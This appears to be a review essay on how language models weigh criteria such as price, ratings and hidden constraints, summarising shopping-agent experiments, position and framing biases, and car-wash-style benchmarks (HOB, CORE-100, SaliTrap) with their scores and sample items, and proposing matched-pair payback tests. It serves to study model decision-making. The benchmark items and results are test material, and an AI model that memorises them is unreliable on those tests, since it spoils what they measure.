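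In the closest recent study, *Retrieval over Reasoning*, Curcio (2026) tested eight language models on energy audits of buildings in New York City. An answer counted as correct if it matched certified auditors' recommendations, rather than being judged by payback. Curcio varied whether the models were given records of similar buildings and whether they reasoned explicitly before answering, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 with a measure that penalises both missed upgrades and unnecessary ones.

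The records of similar buildings raised every model's score by 0.11 to 0.20. Explicit reasoning changed the scores by at most 0.02 in either direction and cost up to 8.4 times as much. The scores measured agreement with an auditor rather than success at finding the shortest payback, so the result doesn't carry over directly. Still, it suggests that models giving retrofit advice may be limited more by missing information about the building than by too little reasoning. If the same was true in the Michigan State study, some of the wrong payback answers came from bad estimates of the savings, and reminding the model in the prompt to consider savings would not have corrected them.

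## How models weigh price against quality when choosing products

When a choice between products is a matter of taste, researchers can't check a model's answer against a formula, but they can study how it chooses by changing one criterion at a time and counting how often the choice changes. If the model uses a one-reason rule, the other criteria should affect its choice only when the products tie on the deciding one, whereas under a compensatory rule, which lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, they should affect it even without a tie.

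### Two products and no stated preference

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 in a simulated online shop. Their software, ABxLab, alters web pages before the model reads them, for example by changing a price or adding a line of text. The researchers gave each model two products from the same category, open in separate browser tabs, and told it to put the best one in the cart. In each of the 50 pairs, prices differed by at most 50% and customer ratings by at most 10 points out of 100.

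In two-thirds of the trials, one product also carried a label. Most of the ten labels were persuasive, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a line naming it the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site. The models completed over 80,000 trials in all, and 30 people each made 50 choices from the same pairs.

The table shows some of the results as gaps, in percentage points, between the chance of choosing a product with the advantage and the chance of choosing one without it. Since the model chooses one of the two products, a gap of 81 points means it chooses the one with the advantage about 91% of the time.

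| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Cheaper, with equal ratings | Favoured by a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4 Mini | 11.1 | 81.2 | 12.4 | 55.5 | 8.5 |
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
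| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | not tested | 9.9 |

Ratings affected product choices more than prices did in 15 of the 17 models. The models therefore had no general tendency to choose the cheapest option, and the payback mistake in the retrofit study probably has a more specific cause than a preference for low prices.

GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always chose the product it was shown first. It came closest to choosing by a single criterion, though that criterion has nothing to do with the products.

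Cherep and colleagues emphasise that the models reacted much more strongly than the people did. Part of that difference may come from averaging. If one person always buys the cheaper product and another always buys the more expensive one, their average price effect is zero, even though each follows a strict rule. A single model answering thousands of times has no such mix of tastes to average out. The comparison shows that a model's choices are more uniform than a crowd's, but not that each person in the crowd weighs the criteria more carefully.

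### Does the rating decide first?

When products had equal ratings, most models became far more sensitive to price. Llama 4 Maverick's price effect rose from 30 points to 93, and o3's from 15 to 83. Cherep and colleagues infer that the models use "hierarchical decision rules", choosing by rating and using price to break ties. That would be a form of lexicographic choice.

But a weighted sum of price and rating predicts the same jump. A price difference that can decide the choice between equally rated products is usually too small to outweigh a much better rating.

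A weighted sum can closely match the data for Llama 4 Maverick. Suppose the model gives 3.35 points to the cheaper product and 4.2 to the higher-rated one, and picks a product that leads by *d* points with probability 1/(1 + e^−*d*). When the ratings are equal, the cheaper product leads by 3.35 points and is chosen 96.6% of the time, a price effect of 93 percentage points. When the ratings differ, the higher-rated product is chosen 99.9% of the time if it is cheaper and 70% of the time if it is more expensive, a price effect of 30 percentage points. These weights were chosen to reproduce the two price effects, but they also imply a rating effect of 70 percentage points, and the measured effect was 65. The price effect jumps from 30 to 93 percentage points even though the weights stay the same, so the jump is not evidence of a hierarchy.

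These figures don't rule out strict lexicographic choice either. Under that rule, price has no effect when the ratings differ, but the original pairs may have included some with tied ratings, where price would decide. The two sets are also hard to compare, because Cherep and colleagues picked new pairs for the equal-ratings test. The original pairs were next to each other in price within their category, but the new ones didn't have to be, so their price gaps may have been wider.

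The models' reactions to the size of a difference are better evidence for a simple rule. Cherep and colleagues created more product pairs, with a wider range of gaps between the products. A cheaper product was more likely to be chosen, but once it was clearly cheaper, a bigger discount added little. Under a weighted sum of actual prices, a product would score higher for costing half as much than for costing 10% less.

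This result shows that the models responded more to which product was ahead than to how far ahead it was. It doesn't show that they let one criterion decide, because tallying also ignores the size of an advantage but uses every criterion. The products also came from a real catalogue, where a product that costs twice as much as its rival is usually better in other ways. A large price advantage may therefore have come with a less impressive product description, which could have partly offset it. The evidence on ratings is weaker still, because Cherep and colleagues report the effect of a "1-point" difference, which would be tiny on the shop's 100-point scale.

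A smaller experiment with 20 sets of three products suggests that both criteria matter. Across six models, being the highest rated had an effect of 74 to 98 points, and being the cheapest had an effect of 42 to 57 points. A strict rating-first rule could produce price effects that large only if many of the sets had a tie for the top rating. Cherep and colleagues also had GPT-4o search the models' written reasoning for the hierarchy, but it was hard to see there.

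### Changing only the price

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, avoided the catalogue problem by raising a product's price while keeping its description the same. They had a model write descriptions and prices for 100 kinds of product, each in five versions from budget to luxury. One choice was between a graphite fishing reel with three ball bearings for $29.99 and an aluminium one with six for $69.99. The model being tested had to answer with only "A" or "B". GPT 5.4 scored the quality of each description from 0 to 100 without seeing the price.

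The researchers paired neighbouring versions and swapped their order to make 800 basic questions. They then multiplied the premium product's price by ten factors between one and two, and in separate questions rewrote its description to make the product slightly better or worse. They also varied the opening sentences about the shopper, which brought the total to about 140,000 questions. They tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though not every model answered every question.

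The regression fits a line to each model's choices. The vertical axis is the log odds that the model answers with the premium product's letter, and the horizontal axis is that product's price on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling is a step of the same size. The slope shows how quickly those odds fall as the price rises. Each pair of products has its own intercept, so a model that nearly always picks the premium knife doesn't distort the slope. The regression also corrects for the order of the options. A similar regression uses quality scores in place of prices.

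The regression uses probabilities that aren't available for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The other ten models were all less likely to choose the premium product when its price was higher, and more likely to choose it when its description was better. On average, doubling the premium product's price relative to the other product's lowered the share of premium choices by 15 percentage points, while doubling its relative quality score raised that share by 44 points.

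These numbers don't mean that quality counts three times as much as price. The average budget product scored 30 for quality and the average luxury product scored 90, so doubling a quality score covers much of the scale, while prices commonly doubled from one version to the next in the basic questions.

Still, the price result is hard to reconcile with the strictest one-reason rules. The premium product was designed to be better and more expensive than its rival, so a model that always chose the better product, or always the cheaper one, would have made the same choice at every premium price. The models' choices changed, so they must have taken some account of the size of the difference. They may not have computed a weighted sum, though, because a model that bought the better product up to some price limit would also react to a rising price.

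Models can miss very small differences between products. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed models a page of eight products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. GPT-4o missed a 1% discount in 26% of trials and a 5% discount in 6%. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed them in 64% and 37% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4 missed each in less than 2%. When the only difference was an extra 0.1 stars on one product's rating, GPT-4o missed it 72% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did.

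Every wrong answer in this test was a dominated option, so choosing it was a mistake whatever the user's tastes. Always choosing the cheapest option would have avoided all the price errors. Some models overlooked the price difference. Other models' explanations cited a preference for the "standard" price or a suspicion that the lower one was a display error.

Price differences also help show how strongly a marketing message affects a model's choices. In ABxLab, labels moved GPT-4o's choices by 31 points in the original pairs and by 62 when ratings and prices were equal. A model that nearly always chooses the labeled product at equal prices might stop once that product costs a few dollars more, so it isn't necessarily following a one-reason rule. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) tests for this by raising the price of the product with the marketing cue until the model chooses it only half the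 time. Over 113,472 trials with seven models, this test distinguished cases that looked alike at equal prices. The price premium at that point has to be interpreted alongside the model's general sensitivity to price, because a model with little sensitivity would accept a large premium for even a weak cue.

### Context, order and position

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a sentence about the shopper would change the choice. Some sentences presented the purchase as a treat (for example, the shopper had just earned a small reward or was browsing staff picks). Others presented it as a practical matter (for example, the shopper was making an ordinary purchase or browsing a page sorted by price). None of the sentences mentioned the quality or price of either product.

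The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product after a "treat" sentence as after a "practical" one. Some of that may be reasonable, since wanting a treat hints at what the shopper cares about. The payment sentences are a cleaner test. The shopper paid either with a gift card or from a checking account and could keep whatever she didn't spend, so a dollar was worth nearly the same in both cases. The gift card still raised the share of premium choices by 36%, while the reward sentence raised it by 248%.

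Sentences that presented a purchase as a treat reliably made models choose the premium product more often, but their effect on how models traded quality against price varied. According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, someone buying a treat pays less attention to price and more to quality. If models worked the same way, the price slope in the regression would become flatter and the quality slope steeper. Both changes occurred in only 26% of the combinations of model and sentence type, just one occurred in 62%, and neither occurred in 12%.

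Context can also carry over from earlier questions in the same prompt. In a test with seven smaller models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, the researchers placed eight example questions about other products before the real one, which didn't say whether the purchase was practical or a treat. The models chose the premium product 49% of the time when all eight examples were practical purchases and 74% of the time when all eight were treats. The examples came without answers that the models could imitate, so the kind of shopping they described must have been enough to influence the choice.

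Larger models were not consistently less affected by context. The two largest Qwen models reacted less to it than the two smaller ones, but the largest Gemma model reacted about three times as strongly as the smallest. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which both reasoned before answering, reacted more than the largest Qwen model. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in the four Qwen models did not reduce the effect, and it increased the effect in two of them. That test covered only one family of fairly small models, so a current leading model might behave differently, but the results give no reason to expect reasoning alone to fix the problem.

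A product's position on the page is easier to call irrelevant, and it had large effects too. Besides their discount test, Allouah and colleagues ran thousands of trials in which they shuffled eight products across two rows of four and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels. They estimated that a product Claude Sonnet 4 would choose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would be chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the two right-hand columns.

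These position preferences don't depend on how the page looks, because they persisted when the models received the products as a plain text list. Telling the models to ignore position did not remove them. An update can reverse them. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favoured the bottom row, while the finished version favoured the top one. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a later poster on the same project by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, presents results for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Position still affected these models' choices, in ways that varied by model, and they still preferred cheaper, better-rated and more-reviewed products.

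### When the user states a preference

The prompts described so far didn't say what the shopper wanted. Cherep and colleagues also gave six of the models a sentence about the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user values highly-rated products." The stated preference dominated the choice. When the user valued expert recommendations, the models almost always chose the product with the expert label, and price and rating lost most of their influence. When the user distrusted experts, the label had almost no effect, while price and rating still mattered. Cherep and colleagues compare these sentences to switches that change which rule the model uses.

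Allouah and colleagues ran a similar test that shows whether any trade-off survives. They compared two prompts that differed only in the sentence "The user is price sensitive." For each prompt they fitted a weighted sum to the model's choices, with one weight for the star rating and another for the logarithm of the price. The weights imply how much more a product can cost, without becoming less popular, if its rating rises by 0.1 stars:

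price increase = e^(0.1 × rating weight / price weight) − 1,

where the price weight is taken without its minus sign. For GPT-4.1 under the ordinary prompt, the rating weight is 9.047 and the price weight 1.750, which gives an increase of 68%.

| Model | Extra price that 0.1 stars can offset | The same for a price-sensitive user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68% | 4.8% |
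| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% | 2.2% |

One short sentence cut the extra amount the models would pay for a better rating to roughly a tenth of what it had been, or less. The models still traded price against ratings, whereas a strict "take the cheapest" rule would have given ratings no weight.

A change this large could easily look like a switch in ABxLab. The products in each pair differed in rating by at most 10 points out of 100, or half a star on a five-star scale. At the price-sensitive rates in the table, half a star would justify paying between 12% and 26% more, so a model would usually choose the cheaper product when the price gap approached 50%. This is only a possible explanation, because the two experiments used different products and mostly different models. Still, a model can have a dominant preference without using a one-reason rule.

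Whether the models favored low prices too strongly depends on what the user meant. "Price sensitive" might mean that she can't spend a dollar more than necessary, or only that she dislikes overpaying. A model that assumes the first meaning will serve some users well and give others a worse product than they wanted. A user who cares about both price and quality therefore has reason to mention both, because a model may treat a single stated preference as nearly the only one she has.

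The sentence also made position matter less relative to price. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row could offset an 80% higher price under the ordinary prompt and an 11% higher price when the prompt described a price-sensitive user. Both prompts told the model to ignore position.

### Drugs, policies and software

Most of this research is about shopping, where a model may have learned habits from product reviews. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used less familiar choices. They asked four small models, with and without extra reasoning, to choose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, safety, durability and how reliably patients would keep taking them. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every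 choice involved a trade-off.

For each model and topic, Freedman and Toni fitted a weighted sum to the answers on 400 problems and used it to predict the answers on 100 new ones. It was right 80% of the time. An unweighted sum of the ratings predicted 69% of the answers, and counting how many attributes favored each option predicted 63%. No method could have predicted every answer, because a model's answers to the same problem, sometimes repeated with the options or attributes in another order, agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

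Some of the weights that Freedman and Toni report can be used to check for a one-reason rule, which they did not test themselves. If one attribute always decided the choice, a one-level advantage on it, such as medium against low, would have to outweigh a two-level disadvantage on all three of the others, so it would need more than two-thirds of the total weight. When Qwen3-14B chose policies, effectiveness had only 40% of the weight, compliance and safety had 22% each, and ease of implementation had 16%. When Ministral-3-14B chose software, reliability had 38%. Neither set of weights is close to a strict one-reason rule, even though the prompt asked the models to name the single most important attribute after choosing, which might have encouraged them to focus on one.

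The models also gave little weight to attributes irrelevant to the goal. In two versions of the drug problem, the researchers replaced durability with packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border. The models named these as the most important attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

The models were less reliable at identifying which relevant attribute had mattered most. They named the attribute with the most influence, according to the fitted weights, only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatches, but not all, were near-ties between two attributes. The researchers took 314 mismatches and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute with the most influence according to the weights changed the choice in 59% of these cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36%.

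## Obvious cues, unstated conditions and paired tests

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four leading language models that the car wash was 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

The short distance is a *cue*, a conspicuous fact that suggests an answer. The need to have the car at the car wash is a *hidden constraint*, an unstated condition that makes that answer unworkable. It rules out walking no matter how much time or fuel walking would save, just as a minimum safety rating rules out any car that falls below it.

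The payback mistake differs slightly from the car-wash one. The cheapest upgrade is a workable choice and sometimes the right one, and finding out whether it is right requires dividing cost by savings. But in both cases, an obvious fact suggests an answer that a second fact can show to be wrong. Researchers have studied questions like the car-wash one much more carefully, and their methods also work for payback questions.

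### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports a test in which the software company Opper put the question to 53 models. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and explain why. On a single try, 42 chose walking, the wrong answer. Over ten further tries, five models always chose driving, 33 never did and the other 15 varied. Of those 530 answers, 106 (20%) were right. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the models were systematically biased toward walking.

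Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question, with the same two options, and 71.5% of them chose driving. That is a better result than those of 46 of the 53 models.

Models sometimes reached the right answer by accident. On its first try, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving, arguing that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. It made the same argument on each of the next ten tries but concluded that the user should walk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to the real reason for driving when it mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into the wash, but it still recommended walking.

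In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay says that the models that fail are typically small or have step-by-step reasoning switched off. Opper's results fit that only loosely. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right all ten times, while Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, was right twice. Hay's colleague Marina Danilevsky says the question no longer works as a test because people discussed it on Reddit and models have since learned the answer.

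### The same curve with and without the car

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how the answer depends on the distance. They used six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which they could run themselves and whose probabilities they could read. For each prompt they calculated a score:

score = ln(probability of "walk" / probability of "drive").

A score above 0 favours walking, and a score of 2.2 means the model is nine times as likely to answer "walk" as "drive". When the prompt put the car wash a short distance away, the six models' average scores ranged from 2.2 to 13.8. All six wrongly favoured walking, and some gave "drive" almost no probability.

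The researchers then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for two errands, washing a car and visiting a coffee shop. The right way to get to a coffee shop depends on the distance, so the score should start high and fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, the score should stay below 0 at every distance.

Instead, both scores followed the same falling, S-shaped curve in all six models. The models recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving somewhere between 800 metres and 3 kilometres. Changing the errand only shifted the curve by a roughly constant amount:

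car-wash score at distance *d* ≈ coffee-shop score at distance *d* + constant.

The largest shift toward driving was in Qwen3.5-27B, where it averaged 13.4 points. Even that model favoured walking when the car wash was close.

Qwen3.5-27B therefore did take the errand into account, but a short enough distance outweighed it. In the car buyer example's terms, the model applied a compensatory rule to a problem that one condition should have settled. The payback shortcut makes the opposite mistake, because it doesn't let high savings make up for a high price.

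The shape of the curve also explains how a model can respond to a fact without changing its answer. Suppose that needing the car lowers the score by 2. If the score starts at 1, the probability of "walk" falls from 73% to 27%, and the model usually gives the right answer. If the score starts at 10, the probability stays above 99.9%, and someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that needing the car had no effect.

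The sweep covers only fairly small models, so leading models may not follow the same curve. To test leading models, Li and colleagues had to rely on the models' answers.

### Five hundred questions with hidden constraints

Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts for their Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) so that their results would not depend on one famous question. In 142 of them, a cue suggests an answer that a hidden constraint rules out. The others include versions without the constraint, with a stronger or weaker cue, or with a hint. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, also graded all the answers.

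On the 142 basic prompts, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average, ranging from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5. Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of constraint.

| Constraint | Example | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object has to be present | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% | 29.4%, 91.1% |
| A step or time window is missed | The shop has already closed | 81.7% | 72.9%, 90.0% |
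| The business doesn't offer the service | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% | 73.9%, 92.6% |
| The method can't do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% | 70.0%, 100% |
| Something needed is not in working order | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% | 84.1%, 96.9% |

The car-wash question therefore belongs to the hardest of the five groups, and people who judged models by it alone would have underestimated them.

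An earlier version of the paper reported that no model exceeded 75%. That figure isn't directly comparable with 84.2%, because a prompt counted as correct only if all ten answers were right, and prompts without a hidden constraint were included. The September 2026 revision reports results separately for prompts with and without a hidden constraint.

For 19 scenarios, the researchers wrote versions with a strong, a medium and a weak cue. The models were right 70.0%, 76.1% and 84.3% of the time, respectively. Part of that rise may come from the simple rule leading to the right answer more often when the cue is weak. In the weak version of the car-wash question, the car wash is two miles away, so a model that considers only the distance may well recommend driving, which is correct.

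Cost cues such as "the free option" are the closest to the payback shortcut, and models resisted them better than the other kinds. Under the earlier version's stricter scoring, models averaged 68.1% on prompts with cost cues (individual models ranged from 54.1% to 76.2%), compared with 59% to 61% on prompts with cues about distance, speed or a suitable-sounding name. But some of the distance and speed prompts require an object to be present, which is the hardest constraint, and none of the cost prompts do. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a low price is a weaker cue than a short distance.

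Li and colleagues also varied the cost from $0 to $500 in a task where the user needs certified documents, which a courthouse can provide and a copy shop can't. Five of the six small models favoured the courthouse throughout. In a control version without the constraint, the preference changed with the cost, as it should. These models could evidently disregard a low price when the cheap option couldn't do the job. Payback is harder because the cheap option does work, so the model has to weigh its price against its savings.

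Other benchmarks give quite different success rates. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models from the Claude and GPT families on 100 short questions in 20 categories. One of the two hardest categories covered unstated physical constraints, with questions such as whether to walk or sail to the dock where a boat is due for repair. The models averaged 40% in this category. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, the two oldest models, scored 0%, so the other six averaged about 53%. The category has only five questions, so a single unusual one could change these figures a lot.

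*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a much larger set of 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but include numbers that make them look like calculation problems. For example, a user might want to light a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to go along with the request 54.8% of the time. Eight of the 12 did so less than 30% of the time.

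These rates don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that a strong model had already answered incorrectly. The selection has a large effect, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 88.9% on the basic HOB prompts and 44.5% on SaliTrap.

In SaliTrap, the more irrelevant numbers a request contained, the less often models rejected it as impossible, and the more often they recognised the problem only after they had started working with the numbers. Both trends held for all four types of problem. This is a warning for anyone who tests models on payback, because Shu and Zhao's retrofit prompt was also full of numbers. Some were relevant, unlike those in SaliTrap, but a model still had to pick them out.

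### Why a right answer proves little

A model that always recommends driving would get the car-wash question right ten times out of ten. It would also be right if the user wanted to return a rental car or have a tyre changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite may have got its perfect score in Opper's test by working out where the car had to be, or only because it tends to say "drive", and the car-wash question alone can't distinguish the two.

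To find out, we can ask about an errand that doesn't need the car. HOB has 141 rewritten prompts of this kind. In one, the user is going to the same car wash, five minutes away, to pick up a gift card, so walking is the right answer. The models averaged 73.9% on these prompts, about ten points lower than on the originals. Llama 4 Scout fell from 80.8% to 51.9%, so it often answered as if the hidden constraint still applied when it didn't.

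This second mistake is *over-application*, acting on a constraint where it does not hold. It usually does less harm than the first. Someone who drives five minutes for a gift card wastes a little fuel, whereas someone who walks to the car wash has to go back for the car. But over-application matters just as much to researchers, because it shows that some of the right answers did not come from understanding the situation.

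*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) also compares the accuracy of 14 models with and without the constraint. Seven were clearly more accurate with it, a sign that they over-apply it. Five did about equally well on both, and the two GPT-OSS models did better without it. Llama 4 was right 79.2% of the time when the constraint was present, but it answered both versions correctly in only 34.2% of pairs.

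HOB's own rewrites are too loose for a precise comparison, because any of the edits might explain a change in a model's answer. The gift-card prompt, for example, adds a friend's birthday and drops a road trip. Li and colleagues checked 100 of these rewrites, which differed from the originals by ten words on average. Only four met the standard the researchers later adopted, a difference of at most two words and at least 80% similarity in characters.

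### Measuring selectivity

A *matched pair* consists of two versions of a question that differ in one fact, which reverses the right answer. In the car-wash case, one version would require the car and the other would not. A model's *selectivity* is then

selectivity = share of "drive" when the car is needed − share of "drive" when it is not.

The second share is the rate of over-application. If a model answers "drive" 95% of the time when the car is needed and 30% of the time when it isn't, its selectivity is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always answers "drive", always answers "walk" or tosses a coin scores 0. A negative score means that the model answers "drive" more often when the car isn't needed than when it is.

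When there are only two options, selectivity also determines the average accuracy over the two versions:

accuracy = (1 + selectivity) / 2.

Any rule that ignores the deciding fact therefore gets exactly half the answers right. An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a selectivity of only 0.4.

### One hundred matched pairs

For a second benchmark, CORE-100, Li and colleagues rebuilt their scenarios as matched pairs by changing one fact in each and keeping the goal and the two options the same. Twenty trained raters then said which option they would choose, without seeing both versions of a scenario in the same round. Two more raters checked that nothing else had changed. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four out of five raters agreed on the answer to each version and those answers differed.

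This check removed many plausible questions. The researchers considered 141 scenarios and excluded some because the supposed constraint was doubtful. For example, many jewellery shops do replace watch batteries, and people can use household bleach to chlorinate a pool. HOB's car-wash scenario also failed, even after a rewrite. In Opper's test, 28.5% of people chose walking, so it might well have been hard to get four out of five raters to agree.

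Ten models answered every version seven times in July 2026. The table ranks them by selectivity.

| Model | Right when the constraint holds | Over-application | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 0.71 |
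| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.87 |

If the test had included only the versions with a constraint, Claude Opus 4.6 would have come first with a perfect score. It comes fourth on the full test because it also applies the constraint in some versions that don't have one. Including those versions moves DeepSeek R1 from fifth to second and GPT-5.4 from seventh to ninth.

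DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the raters, but the comparison favours the raters because Li and colleagues chose the scenarios on which these same raters agreed. A new group of people would probably score lower than 0.87.

Over-application was the more common mistake in every model. Li and colleagues took each model's most frequent answer to each version of a scenario, giving 1,000 combinations of model and scenario. The model switched correctly between the two versions in 720 of them. In 216 it over-applied the constraint by acting on it both times, and in 62 it missed the constraint by following the cue both times. Even GPT-OSS-120B over-applied constraints more often than it missed them, although it had done the opposite on HOB. The two benchmarks differ in both scenarios and grading, so the looseness of HOB's rewrites may explain only part of the reversal.

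The requirement that an object be present was again the hardest constraint, with an average selectivity of 0.54, compared with 0.72 to 0.78 for the others. GPT-5.4 recognised it only 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never missed it. For three of the other constraints (missed steps, services not offered and things not in working order), the ten models together were right more than 99% of the time when the constraint held, but they also acted on the constraint in 21% to 28% of cases where it did not apply. Without the second version of each question, the models would have appeared to have mastered these three constraints.

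The researchers also tested two further versions of each scenario. When they added a clause that stated the constraint, every model was right at least 95% of the time. Adding an irrelevant clause of similar length changed accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points, which shows that the models weren't reacting to just any change in the text.

Repeating a question often revealed little. Across all four versions of the scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 95% of the prompts correctly all seven times, and requiring only five correct answers out of seven didn't raise that figure. When it was wrong about a scenario, it was wrong nearly every time. For a model like this, a researcher learns more by asking about 50 different scenarios than by asking about one scenario 50 times.

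### How grading can hide over-application

Li and colleagues could score CORE-100 with a simple program because the models had to choose one of two options. Many other studies let models answer freely and have another model judge the answers. Li and colleagues tested what can go wrong when using a model as the judge by having GPT-5.4 grade a sample of CORE-100 answers.

The judge received notes about each scenario, including a description of its hidden constraint. These notes were out of date for the versions without the constraint. For example, the judge might read that a sofa was too heavy to carry when the question was about a cushion. It marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct answers to these versions in the sample.

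Such a judge rewards over-application, since it would give full marks to a model that always acted on the constraint and deduct nearly half the points of a perfectly selective one. When the researchers gave the judge neutral instructions without the misleading notes, it agreed with the program on all 480 answers that followed the required format.

HOB's judge did not have this flaw, because its notes indicated when the constraint was absent, but it was still least reliable on those prompts. Two people who regraded a sample agreed with it on 87% and 75% of the answers to prompts without a constraint, compared with at least 89% for the other kinds of prompt. This is another reason to rely more on CORE-100 than on HOB for over-application.

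### A paired test for payback

Menus 1 and 2 already form a matched pair because they differ only in how much upgrade A saves. B pays back first in Menu 1, and A pays back first in Menu 2. Selectivity is the share of answers that name A in Menu 2 minus the share that name A in Menu 1.

| Rule | Menu 1 | Menu 2 | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the cheapest | A | A | 50% | 0 |
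| Take the biggest savings | C | C | 0% | 0 |
| Take the cheapest if it saves at least $200 a year, otherwise the biggest savings | C | A | 50% | 1 |
| Divide cost by savings | B | A | 100% | 1 |

The third rule shows a weakness of selectivity when there are more than two options. It switches to and from A at the right moment but picks the wrong alternative in Menu 1. With two upgrades, a selectivity of 1 means that every answer was right, but with three it doesn't guarantee this, so a researcher also has to report accuracy.

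A single pair is also too easy to get right by luck or with a crude rule. No published study seems to have used matched pairs for payback, but a better test is not hard to design. Suppose A always costs $1,500 and saves either $100 or $400 a year, so it pays back in 15 or 3.75 years. B always pays back in 7.5 years, but its cost varies between pairs.

| Cost of B | Yearly savings of B | "Take the cheapest" | "Take the biggest savings" |
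|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800 | $240 | 1 of 2 right | 2 of 2 right |
| $6,000 | $800 | 1 of 2 right | 1 of 2 right |
| $12,000 | $1,600 | 1 of 2 right | 1 of 2 right |

In the first row, a model could get both answers right by looking only at the savings. The larger cost gaps in the other rows show whether it is using that rule. Varying the gap also shows how a low price influences models. If they wrongly choose A more often as B gets more expensive, the size of the price difference affects their choices. If they wrongly choose A equally often in all three rows, they may be reacting only to which upgrade is cheaper.

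Each question should appear both with A first and with B first. Otherwise, a model that always picks the first option, as GPT-4.1 Nano nearly did when shopping, would look like one that always picks the cheapest.

The test should also include questions that don't state the savings, because Shu and Zhao's prompt didn't state them either. In these pairs, the fact that changes has to be one a model can use to estimate the savings, such as the heating fuel. For example, the owners of the two neighbouring houses from the heating example, one heated with oil and the other with gas, could each be offered a $12,000 heat pump or $3,000 of insulation that cuts the heating bill by 10%. In the oil-heated house, the heat pump pays back in about 10 years and the insulation in 14. In the gas-heated house, the heat pump never pays back and the insulation takes about 42 years.

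Changing "oil" to "gas" therefore reverses the right answer. A model that follows the rule "take the cheapest" picks insulation for both houses, and one that follows "always go electric" picks the heat pump for both. Each rule has a selectivity of 0, and a model's choices show which rule it is following.

Questions that don't state the savings need more care, because the right answer depends on energy prices that the model has to recall or estimate. A researcher should use only pairs whose answers hold across a reasonable range of prices. This pair narrowly passes at last winter's lower oil price, at which the heat pump in the oil-heated house would take 17 years to pay back its cost and the insulation would take 19.

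Comparing questions that state the savings with questions that make the model estimate them would help explain the low payback scores in the retrofit study. A model that is selective only when the prompt states the savings can do the division but lacks the information. A model with a selectivity near 0 on both kinds of question probably isn't using the savings at all.

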